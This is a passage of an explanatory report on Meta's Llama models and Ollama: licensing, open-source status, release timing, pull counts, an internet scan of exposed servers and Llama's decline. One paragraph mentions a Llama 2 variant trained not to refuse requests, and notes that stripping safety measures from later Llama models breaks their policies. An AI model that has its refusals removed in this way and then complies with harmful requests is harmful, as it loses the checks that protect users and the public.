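DeepSeek also put the MIT License on its Llama-based models, and Willison reasonably doubted at the time that this was compatible with Meta's terms. Under the Llama license, DeepSeek owns its modifications and can presumably license them however it likes, but it can't release other people from Meta's conditions on the original weights. A company shipping `deepseek-r1:70b` in a product should follow the Llama 3.3 license as well.

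### Whether Llama is open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept Llama as open source. Its definition rules out licenses that discriminate against people or groups, or that forbid fields of use. Meta's user limit excludes some companies, its European clause excludes people by where they live, and its use policy bans entire fields, such as military work. OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, an entry in a public index of AI models' openness, also treats the license as not OSI-approved.

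Meta has still often called Llama open source. When it released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "open source drives innovation". When asked in its FAQ whether Llama models are open source, Meta doesn't say yes or no, but calls the license a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. That description explains why Meta wants restrictions, but a license with those restrictions fails the OSI's definition whatever the reason. Most people who use Llama through Ollama will never notice the difference. It matters most to Europeans who want the image models and to companies whose work falls under one of the bans.

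### The limits of enforcement

Meta says in its FAQ that it has no access to prompts or answers once someone has downloaded the weights, and Ollama doesn't see local prompts either. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model, but the file will keep working offline if they don't. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, which helps mainly with conduct others can see, such as a missing label or a public service that breaks the use policy.

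Ollama's list of example models includes a Llama 2 variant trained not to refuse requests. The variant doesn't obviously break Llama 2's use policy, which has no rule against removing safety measures. Doing the same to Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 would violate those models' policies, although Meta would probably find out only if someone published the result.

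## How soon Llama releases reached Ollama and how widely they were used

Ollama's users could run most text-only Llama models on the day Meta released them or a few days later. Models that also accept images took weeks to reach Ollama. The pull counts in this table come from Ollama's catalog in May and June 2026.

| Release | Meta's date | Ollama's date | Wait | Pulls (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
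| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | July 18, 2023 | None | 6.8 million (May 2026) |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | April 18, 2024 | None | 24.2 million (June 4, 2026) |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | By July 28, 2024 | 5 days at most | 116.5 million (June 27, 2026) |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | September 25, 2024 | September 25, 2024 | None | 68.5 million (May 2026) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | September 25, 2024 | November 6, 2024 | 6 weeks | 4.5 million (May 2026) |
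| Llama 3.3 | December 6, 2024 | December 6 or soon after | Little or none | 3.8 million (May 2026) |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | Between April 28 and May 15, 2025 | 3 to 6 weeks | 1.7 million (June 27, 2026) |

The exact day is uncertain for three of these. Phoronix's *ollama v0.3 Released With Llama 3.1 Support & Mistral Large 2* reported a pre-release that could run Llama 3.1 and said Meta had introduced the model earlier that week. Meta introduced it on Tuesday, July 23, so Ollama had it by that Sunday at the latest. The evidence for Llama 3.3 is a note in Willison's *41 posts tagged “ollama”*. Willison wrote about the model on December 6 and later added to the note that Ollama had a 43 GB version.

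Ollama first ran Llama 4 in version 0.6.7, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.6.7*. The same notes list Qwen 3 as another addition. Alibaba released Qwen 3 on April 28, 2025, so version 0.6.7 came out on or after that date. It came before version 0.7, whose main feature Ollama announced on May 15.

### Why new designs took longer

To release a model with a familiar design, Ollama has to convert Meta's files to GGUF, quantize them, add a chat template and upload the result. Llama 3's design was mostly familiar. Ollama's *Llama 3* (2024) lists the main changes from Llama 2 as seven times more training data, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a context window twice as long. A GGUF file records the vocabulary and the context length, so a program that already runs Llama 2 needs little new code to handle changes to either.

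Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and training what remained to imitate the predictions of larger Llama models. Willison still had to update Ollama to run them, but the update was ready the day Meta released them.

Llama 3.2 Vision, in contrast, had what Meta called "an entirely new model architecture", with an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers and extra layers through which the language model reads them. Meta left the language model's weights unchanged, so the text part was familiar, but Ollama needed new code for the image part, which it added in version 0.4.0 (NewReleases, *github ollama/ollama v0.4.0*).

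Llama 4 differed further from the earlier models. It is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token. The smaller model, Scout, uses 17 billion of its 109 billion weights, and the larger one, Maverick, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion. Ollama also had to add chunked attention, in which some layers use only the earlier text within a limited block, and a two-dimensional way of marking positions in an image. Ollama (2025) warned that a model can seem to work without such features, but its output may become erratic as the text gets longer.

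That warning comes from the May 15 post, which announced a new engine for models that process images. Product Hunt's *Ollama v0.7* links the engine to that version. Ollama wrote that it had until then relied on llama.cpp for model support and concentrated on ease of use. llama.cpp ran the text and image parts as separate models, and the code connecting them could break particular models. In the new engine, each model's code is self-contained. The engine still used GGML, the library of numerical routines that llama.cpp is built on. Llama 4 already ran in version 0.6.7, so Ollama had probably shipped parts of the engine before announcing it.

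A year later, Ollama went back to llama.cpp for many models. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) introduced version 0.30, which runs GGUF files through llama.cpp, alongside a separate engine for Apple's chips built on Apple's MLX software. Ollama reported speeds up to 20% higher on Nvidia hardware and support for more models. Gentoo Linux's build recipe, *ollama 0.30.10.ebuild*, confirms that Ollama now includes a server built from llama.cpp's original code. A fine-tuned Llama file from outside Ollama's catalog is therefore more likely to run than it was in 2025.

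vLLM, a program for running models on large servers, supported Llama 4 on release day, so the model's new design doesn't fully explain why Ollama took longer. vLLM's developers at Red Hat credited their close work with Meta before the release. Ollama might have been equally quick with the same early access and enough engineers.

### Meta's partnership with Ollama

Meta and Ollama were already partners by then. When Meta released the first ready-made packages of its Llama Stack tools in September 2024, it named Ollama as the way to run them on a single machine, although its detailed list also included Meta's own implementation for that purpose. Other companies, such as AWS and Dell, supplied the packages for cloud services and companies' own servers.

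This partnership covered developer tools, and Meta directed people to its own website and Hugging Face for the weights in its announcement. But Willison also wrote that Meta had "partnered directly with Ollama to help with distribution", which is consistent with the small models arriving on Ollama the same day. In July 2026, Ollama (2026) still named Meta first among the model makers for which it was a "distribution and early-access partner".

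### Why a pull is not a user

The catalog counts downloads, so the number of users could be much smaller or larger. One person may download Llama 3.1 on two computers, try several of its 93 tags, or run an automated test that downloads it every night. A company may download it once for hundreds of employees to use.

Automated downloads have clearly inflated Ollama's pull counts. Around September 2025, its catalog showed 106,400 pulls for `dolphincoder` and 116,500 for `wizard-math`, old models for programming and mathematics. By May 2026, the counts were 940,100 and 937,100. At least ten other little-used models also gained between 820,000 and 855,000 pulls each. Such even growth across unrelated models is far more likely to come from a script repeatedly downloading the whole catalog than from ordinary users.

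Automated downloads could account for nearly all of Llama 4's growth in those eight months. Its count rose from 667,300 to 1.6 million, and if 830,000 of the new pulls were automated, perhaps only 100,000 were not. An extra 830,000 pulls makes little difference to the counts for the most popular Llama models.

Llama 3.1's count also had a burst of growth that is hard to attribute to people. It rose by about 40,000 a day from September until April 17, 2026, when Ollama showed 110.9 million. It then rose by roughly 150,000 a day for three weeks, before slowing to about 50,000 a day until late June. The counts support the claim that Llama 3.1 was far more popular than Llama 4, but they can't be used to estimate how many people used either.

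### What exposed servers had installed

A scan of the internet gives better evidence of which models people kept. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers* in January 2026 after working with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 computers in 130 countries whose Ollama servers answered requests from outside.

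Llama was the most common model family, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted computers, observations or days on which each computer was visible. The agreement between these counts matters because the 13% of computers that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% of computers appeared only once. Many owners kept more than one family, and Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 computers.

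The Q4_K_M format was on 48% of the computers and was the most common format on university, cloud and home networks alike. Ollama installs Q4_K_M by default for many models, which probably had a large effect on what people ran. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of computers, which fits the popularity of Llama 3.1 8B.

The scan covers only machines whose Ollama server was reachable from the internet, so a private laptop with the default settings wouldn't appear. Cloud servers are probably overrepresented, although SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the computers. The scan therefore can't show how many people used Ollama or what share of laptop users chose Llama. Some installed models may also have gone unused.

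"Llama" may cover more than Meta's own models here. The scan's family names look like the design labels in Ollama's packages, where Llama 3.1 is labeled `llama`. A model that another company built on Llama, such as one of DeepSeek's, can have the same label. If the researchers used these labels, Llama's first place partly reflects how many others copied or adapted its design.

### Downloads outside Ollama

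AI-Radar's *Meta Launches Muse Spark* reports that the "Llama ecosystem" had reached 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026, and Memorandum's *Meta's AI Gamble & The End Of Open Source* gives the same total. Both reports are second-hand, and it is unclear whether the total includes downloads through Ollama or downloads of models that other people built on Llama.

The catalog's seven main Llama entries totaled about 223 million pulls in May 2026. If the 1.2 billion downloads include these pulls, Ollama accounted for a little under a fifth of all Llama downloads; if not, its share was smaller. Either way, most downloads went through other channels, though many of those were probably for servers and research rather than personal computers.

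Channels other than Ollama also matter for home use, as download figures for a newer Meta model show. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights designed to run locally, in August 2026. Its Hugging Face page, Meta's *Muse Glimmer*, showed 521,000 downloads that month. LM Studio's *Muse Glimmer*, the model's catalog page for a program that rivals Ollama, showed 250,500 in September.

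### Other explanations for Llama's popularity

Many people would probably have run Llama locally without Ollama. llama.cpp could already run it when Ollama appeared, and other programs besides Ollama made llama.cpp easier to use. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) names LM Studio and Jan among Ollama's competitors. According to the article, people who want to browse models and chat in a graphical window usually choose LM Studio, while developers often run Ollama in the background for scripts and applications.

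Ollama's own contribution is therefore easiest to see among developers. An application built to use Ollama on the user's computer gives that user a reason to install it, and the user can then get a Llama model with one command. Open WebUI, a popular chat interface, and AnythingLLM, a program for asking questions about one's own documents, both work this way. Ollama counts more than 67,000 community-built integrations on GitHub, but this figure comes from a funding announcement and doesn't show how many are in use.

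The quality and size of the models also mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 use the same installer and kind of command, yet Llama 3.1 has almost 70 times as many pulls. Part of the gap comes from its nine extra months in the catalog, but most of it must come from the models themselves. Llama 3.1 8B ran on ordinary laptops and was among the better models of its size in 2024. That December, Willison ran Llama 3.3 70B on a laptop and called it "genuinely GPT-4 class", comparing it to the OpenAI model that had led the field in 2023.

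Llama and Ollama probably helped each other equally. Ollama was a new program, and it was attractive because it could run Meta's widely publicized model on the day of the model's release. Ollama's name suggests that its founders recognized this appeal.

Some programmers also think that Ollama has taken credit that belongs to llama.cpp. In August 2025 a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, wrote that Ollama's makers had "always been allergic to ever mentioning llama.cpp, even when legally required". The claim that they always avoided mentioning it is too strong, because three months earlier Ollama had written publicly that it relied on llama.cpp and had thanked the GGML team. In June 2026 Ollama thanked Gerganov and llama.cpp's other maintainers by name or role.

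The complaint also raises a separate legal issue. llama.cpp is also under the MIT License, and thanking the project in a blog post doesn't satisfy that license's condition about the copyright notice. Ollama's catalog and installer were still real additions, whatever acknowledgment it owed.

### Llama's decline among local users

Llama 4 included no small models like those that had made Llama popular on laptops. The Scout package is a 67 GB download at Q4_K_M, and Maverick is far larger. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation per token than ordinary models of the same size, but the computer still has to hold all the weights. Meta's newest Llama small enough for a typical laptop therefore dates from September 2024.

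It was also poorly received. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged Meta's training data had included answers to the tests used to rank models. Meta later reorganized its AI laboratories. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a middling response to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings.

Other model families narrowed Llama's lead in Ollama's catalog. From September 2025 to May 2026, Qwen's entries gained about 74 million pulls and Llama's about 66 million. Qwen has about twice as many entries, so automated downloads of the whole catalog would have added more to its count. Excluding those downloads, the two families gained about equally. Llama still had almost twice as many total pulls as Qwen, but half of its recent gain came from the small Llama 3.2 models. These are only 1.3 and 2 GB, and many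 older tutorials and scripts probably still use them.

In July 2026 Ollama claimed 8.9 million developers a month, twice as many as in January, and almost a million new installations a week. These figures cover its paid cloud service as well as local use. Llama can't explain much of that growth, since Llama 3.1's pull count rose only 14% between September 2025 and June 2026. The new models listed for November in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) come from companies such as Xiaomi, Ricursive Intelligence and Thinking Machines, and none is a Llama model.

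Meta kept the weights private when it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026. It returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, whose Apache 2.0 license has none of the Llama licenses' limits on company size, use or European residents. Willison (2026) ran an 18 GB version in LM Studio that day and, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, recommended models of this size for machines with at least 32 GB of memory.

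Ollama also offers Muse Glimmer, at first only on Macs with Apple's chips, according to *Muse Glimmer from Meta Superintelligence Labs is now available*, Plushcap's summary of Ollama's announcement. llama.cpp supported the model from the first day, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also published GGUF files in *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, so users no longer depend on Ollama or volunteers to convert the model.

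In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta's desktop setup for it uses two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. The announcement lists llama.cpp and MLX among the programs that run the model but doesn't mention Ollama. Lambert (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026) calls it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.
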